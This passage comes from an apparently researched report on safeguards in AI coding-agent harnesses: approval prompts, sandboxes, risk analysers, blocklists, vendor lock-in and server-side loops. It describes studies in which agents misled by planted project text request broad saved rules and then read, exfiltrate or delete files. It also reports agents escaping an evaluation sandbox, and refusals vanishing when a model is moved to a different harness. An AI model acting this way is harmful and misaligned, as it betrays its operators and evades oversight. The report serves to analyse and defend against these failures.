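An outside test of a similar product gave much worse results. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that harmful outcomes occurred in 14.8% of cases on one benchmark and 62.7% on another when Claude Code's auto mode reviewed the actions. An agent running GLM-5.3-Flash with no reviewer had rates of 19.7% and 71.6%. The paper also introduces a rival reviewer, which had lower rates of 6.7% and 7.8%, so the researchers had some reason to choose tests on which existing products do badly. The results are not direct evidence about Codex, but they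 suggest that a reviewer's score on its developer's own cases may not hold up on someone else's.

### Saved approvals that later cover harmful commands

Codex and Claude Code both offer to turn an approval into a rule that lets future commands with the same beginning run without a prompt. A person who accepts this for a sensible command can therefore also allow later commands they didn't agree to. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had set up at least one shell rule by hand as of June 2026.

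*From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and studies what happens when a saved rule is too broad. In its model, an action can run without a prompt if the sandbox permits it or any saved rule covers it. A new rule can add to these actions but never remove any. Rules match the text of a command, not its purpose, so a rule saved to fetch test data might later let the agent send a private file to a stranger.

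Yang and colleagues put misleading material into software projects and gave agents routine work on them. They first checked whether the agent would request a rule broad enough to allow a particular harmful goal. Then they assumed the user had approved the rule and checked whether the agent reached the goal without another prompt. The goals included reading private files, sending them out and deleting them. They tested each combination of harness and model on 25 cases.

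| Harness and model | Agent requested a broad enough rule | Agent then reached the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 25 | 17 of 17 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 of 25 | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 14 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 25 | 3 of 9 |

The agents requested a broad enough rule in 58 of the 100 cases and reached the harmful goal in 47 of those 58. They never requested such a rule in the unaltered projects. In 33 of the 47 cases, a harmful command matched the saved rule. In the other 14, the agents used other permitted means.

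Claude Haiku reached the goal in nearly every eligible case, while Claude Sonnet often skipped the harmful step and finished the legitimate work another way. Both ran under the same harness and approval system, so the difference comes from the models.

The study's biggest limitation is that no real users took part, so it doesn't show how often a person would agree to the broad rule. The environments were synthetic, with fake credentials. The simulated attacker had access to a copy of the same agent and revised the material after failed attempts, so the percentages measure what a persistent attacker can achieve. A single attempt would probably succeed less often.

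Automatic review might not help here. OpenAI warns in its documentation that broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard, because a command that a rule already allows may never reach the reviewer.

### Approvals that do not match what runs

An approval can also fail without an attacker. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a person who approves a command that saves a set of changes to a project's history. The command that runs is exactly the one they approved, but an automatic step in the project adds other edited files, so the saved version includes a file the person meant to leave out. This happened in 9 of 20 runs.

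Wang tested Claude Code with one model in seven scenarios, with 19 or 20 valid runs each and 138 in total. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the scenarios. In 18 of 19 runs of one scenario, a sub-agent used an approval that belonged to the main agent. In all 20 runs of another, the approved text stayed the same but the computer ran a different program from the one the person would have expected. Claude Code blocked all 19 attempts to get around one tool's limits by using another tool.

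Some of these rates depend heavily on Wang's definition of what an approval covers. For example, Wang counts a saved rule that still works in a later session as a failure, and this happened in 20 of 20 runs. But a person who chooses a lasting rule may want it to work in later sessions. Wang acknowledges that the definition is a research choice and not a record of what users intended.

Wang also built each environment so that a mismatch could occur, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary projects. The runs were not fully independent, because each loaded extra instructions and a summary of an earlier session. The paper is an unreviewed working draft by one author, and it leaves Codex for future work.

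Codex's sandbox might contain some of these failures, since its limits apply to every program that a command starts, unless the user has approved running the command outside the sandbox. Wang's proposed remedy ties each approval to a particular agent and session. This stopped all the failures involving sub-agents and later sessions, but it caught only one of the nine failures in the project-history example, because a check on the request can't detect what other programs do afterwards.

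In both papers, the operator is the victim. Fixing these failures completely would not stop a hostile operator, because that person answers the approval prompts.

### Why the owner can remove every layer

The owner of the computer controls all four layers that restrict the agent. The owner writes the policy rules, chooses the hooks and can rewrite the reviewer's instructions. The owner can also edit Codex's settings in a text editor, although commands inside the sandbox can't change them.

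The same goes for the operating-system sandbox, which takes effect only when Codex requests it. On macOS, for example, Codex starts each command through the system's sandbox program, with a profile that matches the chosen mode. In full-access mode, Codex runs commands without the sandbox.

OpenAI documents full access, and according to its *Sandbox*, users of the desktop app can select it from a menu. The mode has a legitimate use in containers, which may block features that Codex's Linux sandbox needs. When that happens, OpenAI tells users to let the container provide the isolation and run Codex inside it with full access. Removing the mode would break this setup and do little to stop a determined owner, who can change the published source.

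Full access leaves in place the safeguards in the model's weights and on OpenAI's servers. For example, Trębacz and colleagues note that the model's training to follow policy still applies.

OpenAI also offers a cloud version of Codex, which runs in containers that the company manages. This protects the user's own computer, and although the user can turn on internet access, OpenAI controls the container's boundary. These limits don't constrain someone who chooses the local version.

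### An employee on a managed machine

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator can set requirements that Codex users can't override. These can rule out full access, make automatic review compulsory, add hooks and forbid particular commands. If a user chooses a setting that breaks a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies them. An administrator's command rules can only add restrictions, and the strictest matching rule applies.

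OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system in which an administrator lists the permission profiles that employees may select. Codex refuses any profile that isn't on the list, including ones that OpenAI adds in later versions. This is a sensible default because a company doesn't have to notice each new option to block it.

An administrator can install the requirements on the computer or have Codex fetch them from OpenAI when the employee signs in with a company account. OpenAI calls the fetched version best-effort, because Codex continues without those requirements if it can't reach the service and has no valid saved copy. A company that depends on them would do better to install them on the machine too.

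Codex's protections also have smaller gaps. On Windows, an administrator's ban on reading certain files applies to Codex's own file tools but not to the shell commands it runs. Administrators can also set different sandbox requirements by computer name, but OpenAI warns them not to treat the name as proof of a computer's identity.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company applies these controls to its own staff. The setup rules out full access, allows expected websites and asks for approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones. Staff have to sign in through the company's workspace, which makes their Codex activity available in its compliance logs. The security team can then compare an alert from a computer with the original request and the approval decisions. The account doesn't measure how well this arrangement works.

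All these requirements apply only to Codex. They are good protection against an impatient employee who would otherwise turn on full access, but they don't affect a different harness that the employee installs. To guard against that, the company also needs to control what software can run or which sites the computer can reach.

### The skill and time it takes

An operator can avoid Codex's checks by changing a documented setting, editing the source or writing another harness. The times below are estimates, because OpenAI's documentation gives none and Barbaste and colleagues studied source code, not people trying to change it.

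Changing the setting takes no programming. A person has to find the option, read the warning and accept the risk, which should take a few minutes. On an unmanaged computer, this removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox, so the owner has little reason to do anything harder. On a managed computer, Codex will refuse the change if the administrator has prohibited it.

Editing the source requires a programmer who can read Rust, the language Codex CLI is written in, and build a large project. The programmer needs to understand only the code that controls approvals and sandboxing, and a coding agent could help find it. The work might take someone who knows Rust between a few hours and a couple of days, and a newcomer to the language considerably longer.

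A fork also needs continuing work because Codex changes quickly. Between Barbaste and colleagues' April and July snapshots, OpenAI released the automatic reviewer and reworked the Linux sandbox. The owner of a fork has to merge such changes or fall behind. Forking makes most sense for someone who wants to keep Codex's memory and context management but change a behaviour that the settings don't cover. An employee might also fork Codex to avoid an administrator's requirements, but would need permission to run the altered program.

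Someone with basic programming skills can write another harness in perhaps an afternoon, if a loop like mini-SWE-agent's is enough. The new harness doesn't have to bypass Codex's approvals or an administrator's requirements, because it contains neither.

An agent harness is easier to build without Codex's protections than with them. Barbaste and colleagues found that a built-in operating-system sandbox takes thousands of lines of code and is among the largest features in the harnesses they studied. A developer has to write or borrow all of that code to match Codex's safety, but can leave it out and still have a working agent.

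A ready-made open harness can also replace Codex. OpenCode, for instance, gives GPT models a version of Codex's file-editing format and by default allows most actions inside the project folder without asking for approval.

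## OpenHands, Hermes and Pi: safety checks the user can replace

OpenAI gives Codex CLI a full set of checks and lets the owner turn them off. The developers of three other open harnesses leave more of the choice to the user from the start. OpenHands is a kit for programmers who build their own agents, and they can swap its safety checks for others. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, is a personal agent that people can also reach through chat apps, and it has a few checks that no setting removes. Pi is a coding agent with a deliberately small core and almost no checks.

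### How OpenHands rates an action

In OpenHands, components called analysers rate the risk of each action before it runs, and a separate confirmation policy uses the rating to determine whether a person has to approve the action. OpenHands' *Security*, a page on the system's architecture, defines four ratings. The last column shows how the risk-based policy handles each rating by default.

| Rating | Typical actions | Result |
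|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading files, searching | Runs |
| Medium | Editing or creating files | Runs |
| High | Deleting files, system commands, gaining extra privileges | Waits for approval |
| Unknown | Anything the analysers could not rate | Waits for approval |

A developer can lower the threshold so that medium-risk actions also wait.

Barbaste and colleagues found four analysers in the July 2026 source code:

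- One uses the agent's own model, which adds a risk rating to each tool call it writes.
- One sends the action and recent conversation to an outside service run by the security company Gray Swan.
- One compares the action with patterns typical of dangerous commands and prompt injections.
- One looks for particular dangerous operations, such as downloading a program and running it immediately.

OpenHands' documentation is inconsistent about which model rates a proposed action. One guide says a separate model does, while the architecture page says the model that proposed the action also rates it, with no additional call. Barbaste and colleagues' reading of the code supports the second account. If so, a model misled by hidden text may also give a misleading rating. OpenHands acknowledges that the model can be manipulated, and offers the pattern-based analysers as a layer that doesn't depend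 on the model's judgment.

The pattern analyser looks for dangerous commands only in what will run. If the model lists a folder while reasoning that it should avoid deleting anything, the word "delete" in its reasoning doesn't raise the rating. But the analyser looks for injection phrases everywhere, including in the reasoning, because they can affect the model wherever they appear.

When a developer combines several analysers, OpenHands uses the highest rating. It chose this over an average because the analysers process the same material and so aren't independent, and because a maximum is easier to audit. The disadvantage is that each added analyser can raise a rating but never lower it, which brings more false alarms.

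According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenHands treats an analyser crash as a "high" rating, so the risk-based policy asks the user for approval. If an analyser works but can't rate an action, it returns "unknown", which OpenHands ignores by default when any other analyser gives a definite rating. One "low" and one "unknown" therefore produce "low". A stricter setting asks for approval whenever any analyser returns "unknown".

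Suppose hidden text on a web page causes the model to try to download and run a script. The model rates the action as low risk, but another analyser recognises the combination of downloading and running, and rates it as high risk. The combined rating is therefore high, and the risk-based policy asks the user whether to proceed. Under a policy that never asks, the script runs despite the same rating.

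### Turning confirmation off is a supported use

OpenHands offers three ready-made policies: ask the user about every action, ask only about risky ones, or never ask. It recommends the last for fully autonomous agents and trusted environments. There is good reason to offer that option, since an agent running overnight in a disposable container has nobody to answer its prompts.

A developer selects the confirmation policy in their own program. They can also change it for a single conversation through a request to the OpenHands server, documented in OpenHands' *Set Conversation Confirmation Policy*. Developers can write their own policies and analysers using the base components described in the OpenHands class reference. Someone who already uses the kit can probably change the policy in a few minutes. The change requires no fork, and the program does not treat it as tampering.

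The analysers classify actions but never block them, so they can't make up for a permissive policy. Adding an analyser doesn't change the policy either, so a developer who sets up only the analyser may get ratings that never interrupt the agent. OpenHands states that its pattern-based checks don't replace a sandbox and advises developers to run the agent in a container as well.

### The commands Hermes always blocks

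Hermes compares each shell command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting folders or stopping system services. Nous Research's *Security* describes three ways to handle a match. In the default mode, a second model approves commands that look safe, refuses those that look dangerous and asks the user about uncertain cases. In manual mode, Hermes always asks the user. The user can also turn approvals off.

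The second model does much less than Codex's automatic reviewer. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes limits the model's answer to 16 tokens, enough for a verdict of approve, deny or escalate. If Hermes asks the user and gets no reply within five minutes, it doesn't run the command. By default, it also blocks dangerous commands in scheduled jobs, where no one is available to answer.

Hermes also has a short list of commands that it won't run in any mode. Barbaste and colleagues counted twelve patterns on the list in July 2026, including wiping the whole file system, formatting a disk, shutting the computer down and starting a program that copies itself until the machine stops responding. Hermes checks the list before a command reaches the approval system, so even a user who clicks "always allow" can't get past it. Nous Research tells people who legitimately need one of these commands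 to run it outside the agent.

At startup, Hermes also reads one of the settings that turn off approvals, and it does not read that setting again while it runs. Barbaste and colleagues explain that this prevents a skill (a set of instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of task) from changing the setting during a session if someone has planted hostile instructions in the skill.

Users can write extra rules that still apply when approvals are off. Nous Research's *secure hermes on a work machine* recommends such rules, together with manual approvals, for computers that hold an employer's data. But the rules are in settings the user can edit, so they serve as a reminder to a careful employee. An employee who wants to remove them can do so, whereas a locked Codex configuration might prevent this.

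Hermes handles saved approvals more carefully than the systems that Yang and colleagues tested, though not consistently. It can review a user's past approvals and suggest making some permanent, but it never suggests this for a destructive command, however often the user has approved it. The ordinary approval prompt has no such restriction, so a user who answers "always" to a deletion can permanently allow that kind of command. Nous Research's example of a saved list includes the standard delete command.

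### What the blocklist stops

The blocklist is useful against accidents. A model that gets a file path wrong might try to delete the entire disk instead of one folder, and a user who has turned approvals off won't be there to notice. Blocking the command rarely gets in the user's way, because hardly anyone wants an agent to erase a whole disk. The block also produces no prompt, so it doesn't add to approval fatigue.

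The list also stops a prompt injection that aims to destroy the computer, if the command matches one of its patterns. It does much less against an injection that aims to steal a password or a private document, because copying a file isn't one of the catastrophic commands it blocks. Hermes has other defences for that, including scans of project files for hostile instructions. Nous Research warns that even user-written rules can't track everything a renamed program or a script might do. For containment, it recommends an isolated environment with limited access to files, passwords and the network.

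An operator can remove the list by editing the source. Hermes is written in Python and its code is public, so a competent programmer could probably make the change within an hour, though that is an estimate. The change would gain the operator little, because they can already run any of these commands in a terminal, as Nous Research suggests.

The listed commands also mostly damage the computer that runs them. An intact copy of Hermes therefore does little to stop an operator who wants to break into someone else's system. The April version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026) describes Hermes as a personal agent with one trusted operator, and its safeguards as protection for that person against the model's actions.

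### Pi's case for leaving the checks out

Pi's documentation tells users to treat commands from the model as untrusted, but Pi doesn't require approval before every tool call. Its tools can read, change and run anything the user's account can. Pi has no built-in sandbox, and its maintainers generally don't accept this as a security bug.

This is deliberate. In security documentation quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, Pi's maintainers argue that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". A user who believes the agent is contained may take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as giving it passwords or leaving it unattended.

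Pi's maintainers recommend putting the limits outside Pi. Running Pi directly under a separate user account narrows what it can reach. Running all of it in a container or virtual machine usually gives the strongest practical protection, provided the user doesn't also give it passwords and network access. Users can also isolate only the built-in tools, but the maintainers warn in a guide to these arrangements that this doesn't constrain Pi itself or extensions that run outside the isolated environment.

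Pi does have one built-in safety check. When a project folder contains its own settings or extensions, Pi asks the user whether to trust the folder before loading most of them. This stops a downloaded project from silently running its own code at startup. The check doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards, and Pi loads some instruction files from the folder even if the user declines.

Users who want approvals can add them to Pi. Its developers provide an example extension of about 80 lines that asks the user before running certain dangerous commands. In *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, a user called ptgamr describes adding a sandbox and automatic review too, because a container, the maintainers' preferred solution, becomes awkward when a project itself relies on containers or other services on the host computer. A user who finds containers inconvenient and can't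 build an alternative has very little protection.

OpenCode's defaults are also permissive, but its developers kept a permission system. By default, it asks the user before the agent reaches outside the project folder, reads files that typically hold passwords, or continues a repeating loop.

### Enforcing safety in the harness or in infrastructure

Many engineers who build agents for companies hold that safety can't depend on the model following instructions. *Engineering the harness*, by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls it fragile to ask an agent in a prompt not to do something, and recommends withholding the tool instead. For example, an agent that only answers questions about code gets tools that can read files but not write them. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on code-based agents, also places sandboxes and permission boundaries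 in the harness. It lists human oversight of safety-critical actions among the open problems.

In *Agent harness engineering*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) argues that capabilities are moving into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy must be enforced as infrastructure. The article cites a July 2026 incident in which agents in a frontier laboratory's evaluation escaped their sandbox and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that developers can't rely on a capable model to stay within its task, but weaker evidence that infrastructure is the solution, because the sandbox that failed was itself infrastructure.

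Others doubt that checks in the harness can stop an agent. In *Just Talk To It*, a 2025 post about working with coding agents, Steinberger wrote of Claude Code's hooks that "no hook will stop them if they are determined". This was a passing remark, not backed by a test. The claim is plausible for a hook that inspects the text of a command, since a model may find another way to get the same result. It applies much less to a missing tool or a blocked network connection, unless the agent has another tool that can do the same thing.

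Hermes's and Pi's developers agree on most of this question, though the two harnesses look like opposite answers to it. An undated version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* calls the operating system the only security boundary against a hostile model and describes every check inside the agent's own process, including the approval system, as a heuristic. Pi's maintainers and Shaket could accept that. The remaining dispute is whether imperfect checks are worth having in addition to isolation.

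How well Pi's argument holds probably depends on the check. It is strong against frequent approval prompts, which users often accept out of habit. It is weaker against Hermes's blocklist, which shows no prompts and so is unlikely to make users careless, especially as Nous Research states the blocklist's limits. It is also weaker against Codex's sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

Both sides can be right because both assume a cooperative operator. Thoughtworks and Shaket address organisations that want to keep their own agents within limits, and Pi's maintainers address users who will set up a container if they understand the danger. They disagree about how such people can best protect themselves from a model that makes mistakes or follows hidden instructions. An operator who wants to harm someone else can select OpenHands' never-ask policy, edit Hermes or run Pi unmodified.

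## Claude Code: attempts to tie a model to its vendor's harness

OpenHands, Hermes and Pi work with models from several vendors. If a vendor wanted the checks in its own harness to apply to everyone who uses its model, it could refuse to serve the model to any other program. Anthropic partly did this in January 2026, when it stopped subscribers from using their Claude accounts in outside harnesses. In March it accidentally published Claude Code's source code, and a programmer used AI agents to rewrite the core of Claude Code within hours.

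### The January block on subscription logins

Anthropic sells access to Claude by subscription and through an API, its interface for programmers. A subscription costs individuals a flat $20 to $200 a month, and the user signs in with a Claude account. The API charges for each token, and programs use an API key to identify who pays. OpenCode and some other outside harnesses let people use their subscriptions by presenting themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

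These logins stopped working around 9 January. VentureBeat reports that Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against such imitation. He said outside harnesses caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose, and users often blamed the model for a harness's errors. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), he also said the traffic came without Claude Code's usual telemetry (automatic reports on how a program is running), which made it harder to set rate limits and help customers.

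Many developers thought the real reason was cost. One estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200. Another, Mark Jaquith, asked why Anthropic would care which program subscribers use, since the same usage limits apply in all of them. But a flat price generally works only if most customers stay well below their limits, and people who leave an agent running overnight in an outside harness are less likely to stay below theirs.

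OpenCode users lost a cheap way to use Claude, but they could still pay for it through the API. Some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenCode's developers introduced their own $200 monthly plan, which reportedly provided Claude through an enterprise API service. With OpenAI's help, they also released a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Changes to the terms since January

Anthropic has changed its position several times since then:

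| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Subscriptions stop covering outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Users can pay for extra usage or use an API key. |
| May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses and other automated use, to begin on 15 June. |
| 15 June | Anthropic pauses the credit plan before it takes effect. |
| 7 October | Some subscriptions gain a monthly credit for the API. |
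| 12 November | A new usage policy forbids the resale of subscriptions through proxies. |

The April explanation was about capacity. In The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, says that Anthropic hadn't built its subscriptions for the way people use these tools. Part of the problem was caching, which lets the server reuse what it has already processed when a harness resends a conversation. Anthropic designed Claude Code to make this happen as often as possible, but many outside tools did it badly, so the same task could cost Anthropic more when run through them.

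Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. Cherny replied that he had just submitted changes to OpenClaw to improve its caching. That makes the capacity explanation more believable, though Anthropic could also have had commercial reasons.

The credit announced in May would have let subscribers use outside harnesses again, but at API prices. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) gives the amounts for individuals as $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on the plan. The credit would also have paid for automated runs of Claude Code. The proposal therefore distinguished interactive use from automated use, regardless of which company had written the software.

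Theo Browne, a developer and YouTuber, told users of several outside tools that the plan would cut their usage by a factor of 25. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that OpenAI responded by offering new business customers two free months of Codex.

The rules since the June pause are unclear. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that "third-party app usage" still counts towards a subscription's ordinary limits. But Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, reproduces a warning in Pi that Anthropic charges for third-party harnesses by the token, on top of the subscription. Anthropic's notice may refer only to apps that use the Agent SDK, its kit for building agents.

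Under Anthropic's current terms, set out in *Legal and compliance*, developers may not offer a Claude account login in their own products or send requests through their users' subscriptions, and should use API keys instead. A company may include Claude Code in a product if it leaves the program unmodified and each user signs in with their own account or key.

According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the October credit for the two larger individual plans is $100 or $200 a month, equal to the plan's price. Team plans receive up to $500, and the $20 plan receives nothing. Subscribers can't spend the credit on interactive use of Claude Code, but they can spend it on API requests from any harness. Nine months after the block, Anthropic was therefore giving some subscribers credit they could use in OpenCode.

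### How much the block did for safety

The block affected what people paid and which kind of account they used, but it did little to control what they did with the model, because the API remained open to any harness. Switching to an API key takes a few minutes and no programming if the harness already supports one. The higher price might deter a hobbyist who wants to run an agent for days, but an organised group could pay it.

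Anthropic's rules on harmful use also apply in any harness. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) covers everyone who submits a request, including API customers and users of products built on Claude. The company's monitoring (covered in a later section) doesn't require people to use Claude Code.

The block may have slightly benefited well-meaning subscribers, since Claude Code's default checks are stricter than OpenCode's. But requiring the vendor's harness does not ensure that its checks run, because users can turn most of them off.

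The November policy is more clearly related to safety. iXBT's *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) reports that it bans reselling subscriptions through proxies, misrepresenting end users, and paying for access with stolen or false payment details. A reseller can put dozens of strangers behind one account, which makes it hard for Anthropic to trace a harmful request to a person or notice when a banned user returns. The rule won't deter people who already use stolen cards, but it gives Anthropic explicit grounds to close a reseller's account.

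Anthropic has had less trouble restricting companies than programs. In 2025 it withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API, and it cut most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding product, at less than a week's notice. In January 2026 staff at xAI, a rival AI company, reportedly lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor. According to VentureBeat, this was a separate action, based on a rule against using Claude to build competing products. In each case Anthropic knew which customer to restrict and didn't have to identify software from its traffic.

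### How Claude Code's source became public

Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a compressed program that is hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file developers use to translate the compressed code back into the original. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the release to 30 March. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and announced it on X.

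The code had more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic said a packaging mistake caused the release, which it said exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company withdrew the version, but people had already forked the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub.

The release didn't include Claude's weights or give anyone free access to the model. Anyone who ran a copy of the code still needed either an Anthropic account or another model to connect it to.

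The exposed code also did little for people who only wanted an agent without checks, since open harnesses already made that easy. It was more useful to people who wanted a full-featured harness with Claude Code's methods for managing context and coordinating several agents.

The exposure could be a bigger problem for people who rely on Claude Code's checks. An outsider can study the permission code for mistakes and write a prompt injection that exploits one. Defenders can find and report the same mistakes, which is a common argument for publishing security code deliberately.

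### Claw Code and its clean-room claim

Claw Code, the best-known rewrite, began the same day. According to project documentation hosted by Mintlify, its developer heard about the exposure at 4 a.m. on 31 March and had moved the core features to Python before sunrise. Barbaste and colleagues report that the project gained about 100,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) within days.

AI agents did much of the work. The author used oh-my-codex, which coordinates agents running in OpenAI's Codex. Some agents reviewed code in parallel, while others kept working in a loop until the result passed a further check. According to an early copy of the project's introductory file (README), *Claw Code*, another developer used OpenCode agents to write a separate version in Rust, with one agent handling the implementation. The code in a later copy, UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, was about 96% Rust.

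The speed is impressive, but the first night's work did not replace half a million lines of code. The early README describes the Python version as a basic foundation, with a much more capable one to come. The account also comes from the project itself, and the developer clearly knew how to direct a group of agents. A programmer without that experience would probably have needed longer.

The project calls itself a clean-room rewrite that copies no proprietary source. In a traditional clean-room project, one group studies the original program and describes what it does. Another group, which has never read the original code, writes a new program from the description. This separation is evidence that the second group didn't copy the code.

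Claw Code's own account doesn't support the term "clean-room." The early README describes a single session that went from reading the structure of the original harness to producing a working Python program. The author says they did not keep the original code, but the account doesn't describe any separation between those who read the original and those who wrote the new program. This doesn't prove that anything was copied.

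The difference might matter a great deal to a court, but it matters less for safeguards, because a successful copyright claim could remove the main project but not every copy. Programmers could also write a similar harness from Claude Code's public documentation and behaviour, without using the exposed source.

### Qwen Code and Google's closed successor

Alibaba could build Qwen Code without a leak or a clean-room claim because Google had released Gemini CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute the code. Alibaba forked Gemini CLI and adapted it to its own Qwen models. Barbaste and colleagues place Qwen Code among several harnesses, including Moonshot's Kimi CLI, that Chinese companies offer alongside their open-weight models. These companies can encourage people to use their harness by making it work well with the model, but they can't require anyone who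 has downloaded the weights to use it.

Google has since moved its own development to a closed program. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced on 19 May that Antigravity CLI would succeed Gemini CLI. Lyalin and Mullen wrote that users now needed several agents to work together, and Google could serve them better with one product and a shared system behind it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Google distributes the new program without its source code.

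FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) criticises Google for steering open-source users towards a proprietary product. The complaint is understandable, since hundreds of people had contributed to Gemini CLI. But the licence still covers the versions Google published, so Alibaba can keep developing Qwen Code, though it can't expect to take improvements from Antigravity CLI.

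From 18 June, Google also stopped serving Gemini CLI, its old harness, to free users and subscribers to its consumer plans. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that these users can no longer sign in to the program with a Google account. Business customers kept their access, and anyone with a paid API key can still use Gemini CLI. Like Anthropic, Google now limits consumer accounts to particular programs but doesn't limit the paid API this way.

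### Why a server can't normally verify the program

Each message to a vendor's server carries a credential, such as an API key, along with the prompt. The credential identifies the account but not the program that sent the message, because the owner of the computer can give the credential to any program.

The message can include a statement that it comes from Claude Code, but a program on the user's computer wrote that statement too. A secret built into the official program doesn't solve the problem, since the vendor has to send it to every user. Encryption protects the message from strangers on the network, but not from the owner of the computer that sends it.

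The server also can't detect whether the approval step took place. For example, after deleting a folder, the original Claude Code and a copy without the approval prompt can send the same report that the deletion succeeded.

A vendor can still look for differences in timing, volume or telemetry, but these clues point to unusual traffic rather than a particular program, and they can be wrong. In January, Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned some users' accounts, and the company had to reverse the bans. PiunikaWeb reports that within hours a developer had posted a patch he expected to restore access for a while. Stricter rules would catch more outside harnesses but also ban more ordinary customers.

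### What hardware attestation would change and cost

Hardware attestation could provide stronger evidence. A security chip in the user's computer holds a secret key that software can't read. As the computer starts, the chip records which software loads, and it can later sign that record with the key. The server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. If someone has altered the harness, the record no longer matches, and the server can refuse the request.

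For this to work, the record has to cover the operating system as well as the harness, because an owner with full control of the operating system could start the genuine program and then change it in memory. The computer would have to prevent this, much as phones often do. Many programmers' computers don't, particularly those running Linux.

Attestation would cause problems even for honest customers. Programmers run agents in containers, on rented servers and on older computers, where a suitable chip may be missing or inaccessible. The vendor would have to approve every new version of the harness and perhaps of the operating system. The record would also give the vendor more information about each customer's computer.

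Attestation would be hardest to require for the API, because its customers pay to connect Claude to programs they write themselves. The vendor would have to either inspect and approve each customer's software or exempt API customers. If it exempted them, an adversary could use the API too. Attestation is more practical for subscriptions alone, where it would mainly protect the vendor's prices.

A genuine, unmodified harness may also run without a person supervising it, because other software can give it tasks. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable components. Omnigent, a program from the software company Databricks, coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses. To make approvals compulsory, the vendor would also have to remove the settings that turn off approval prompts, and the operator could still approve everything.

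### Running the whole loop on the vendor's machines

A vendor can avoid the identification problem by running the harness itself. The user sends a task, and the vendor's computers run the loop, check each tool call and carry it out, so the user has no copy of the harness to modify. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex works this way. Google says Antigravity includes a "server-side harness", but Lyalin and Mullen don't explain how much of the loop runs there.

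Claude Duet, which Anthropic introduced on 21 October, shows what this allows. According to Inc. Russia, the assistant runs on a virtual machine with its own browser and keeps working when the user's computer is off. It asks for consent before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It won't trade securities or transfer money between accounts even if the user agrees. A separate classifier and extra instructions make it refuse to pass on the most sensitive data, such as bank card numbers.

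The user can't override the ban on trades and transfers by changing a setting or editing code, as they could with an approval prompt in a local harness. The ban can therefore restrain the operator as well as the agent. It covers only the agent's own actions, so the user could still ask Duet for advice and make the trade by hand.

Hosting the loop is expensive for the vendor, which has to supply a computer and a browser as well as the model. Duet checks a user's connected accounts only every few hours because constant checks would quickly use up the subscription's limits. The user also has to give the vendor's system access to their email, documents and other accounts. A programmer may need the agent to work with private files or equipment that only a local computer can reach. If the vendor sends those actions to a program on that computer, the owner can change how the program carries them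 out.

Duet's restrictions also apply only to Duet. An operator who wants an agent to move money can build one on the API without Anthropic's harness. To make a hosted loop compulsory, Anthropic would have to stop selling direct access to its models, and companies that build their own products on Claude would have to redesign them or switch to a competitor. A vendor could limit this disruption by keeping only its most dangerous capabilities inside a hosted loop and selling the rest through an ordinary API.

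## ARTEMIS: whether refusals survive a change of harness

When an operator calls a hosted model through the API from their own harness, the model's trained refusals still apply, but the operator controls most of the prompt. The same model may therefore refuse a task in one harness and carry it out in another.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and human professionals the same job, an authorised attempt to break into a university's network. Agents running in two existing harnesses refused. The same or related models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built for such work, and the better version of ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten humans.

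### The test on the university network

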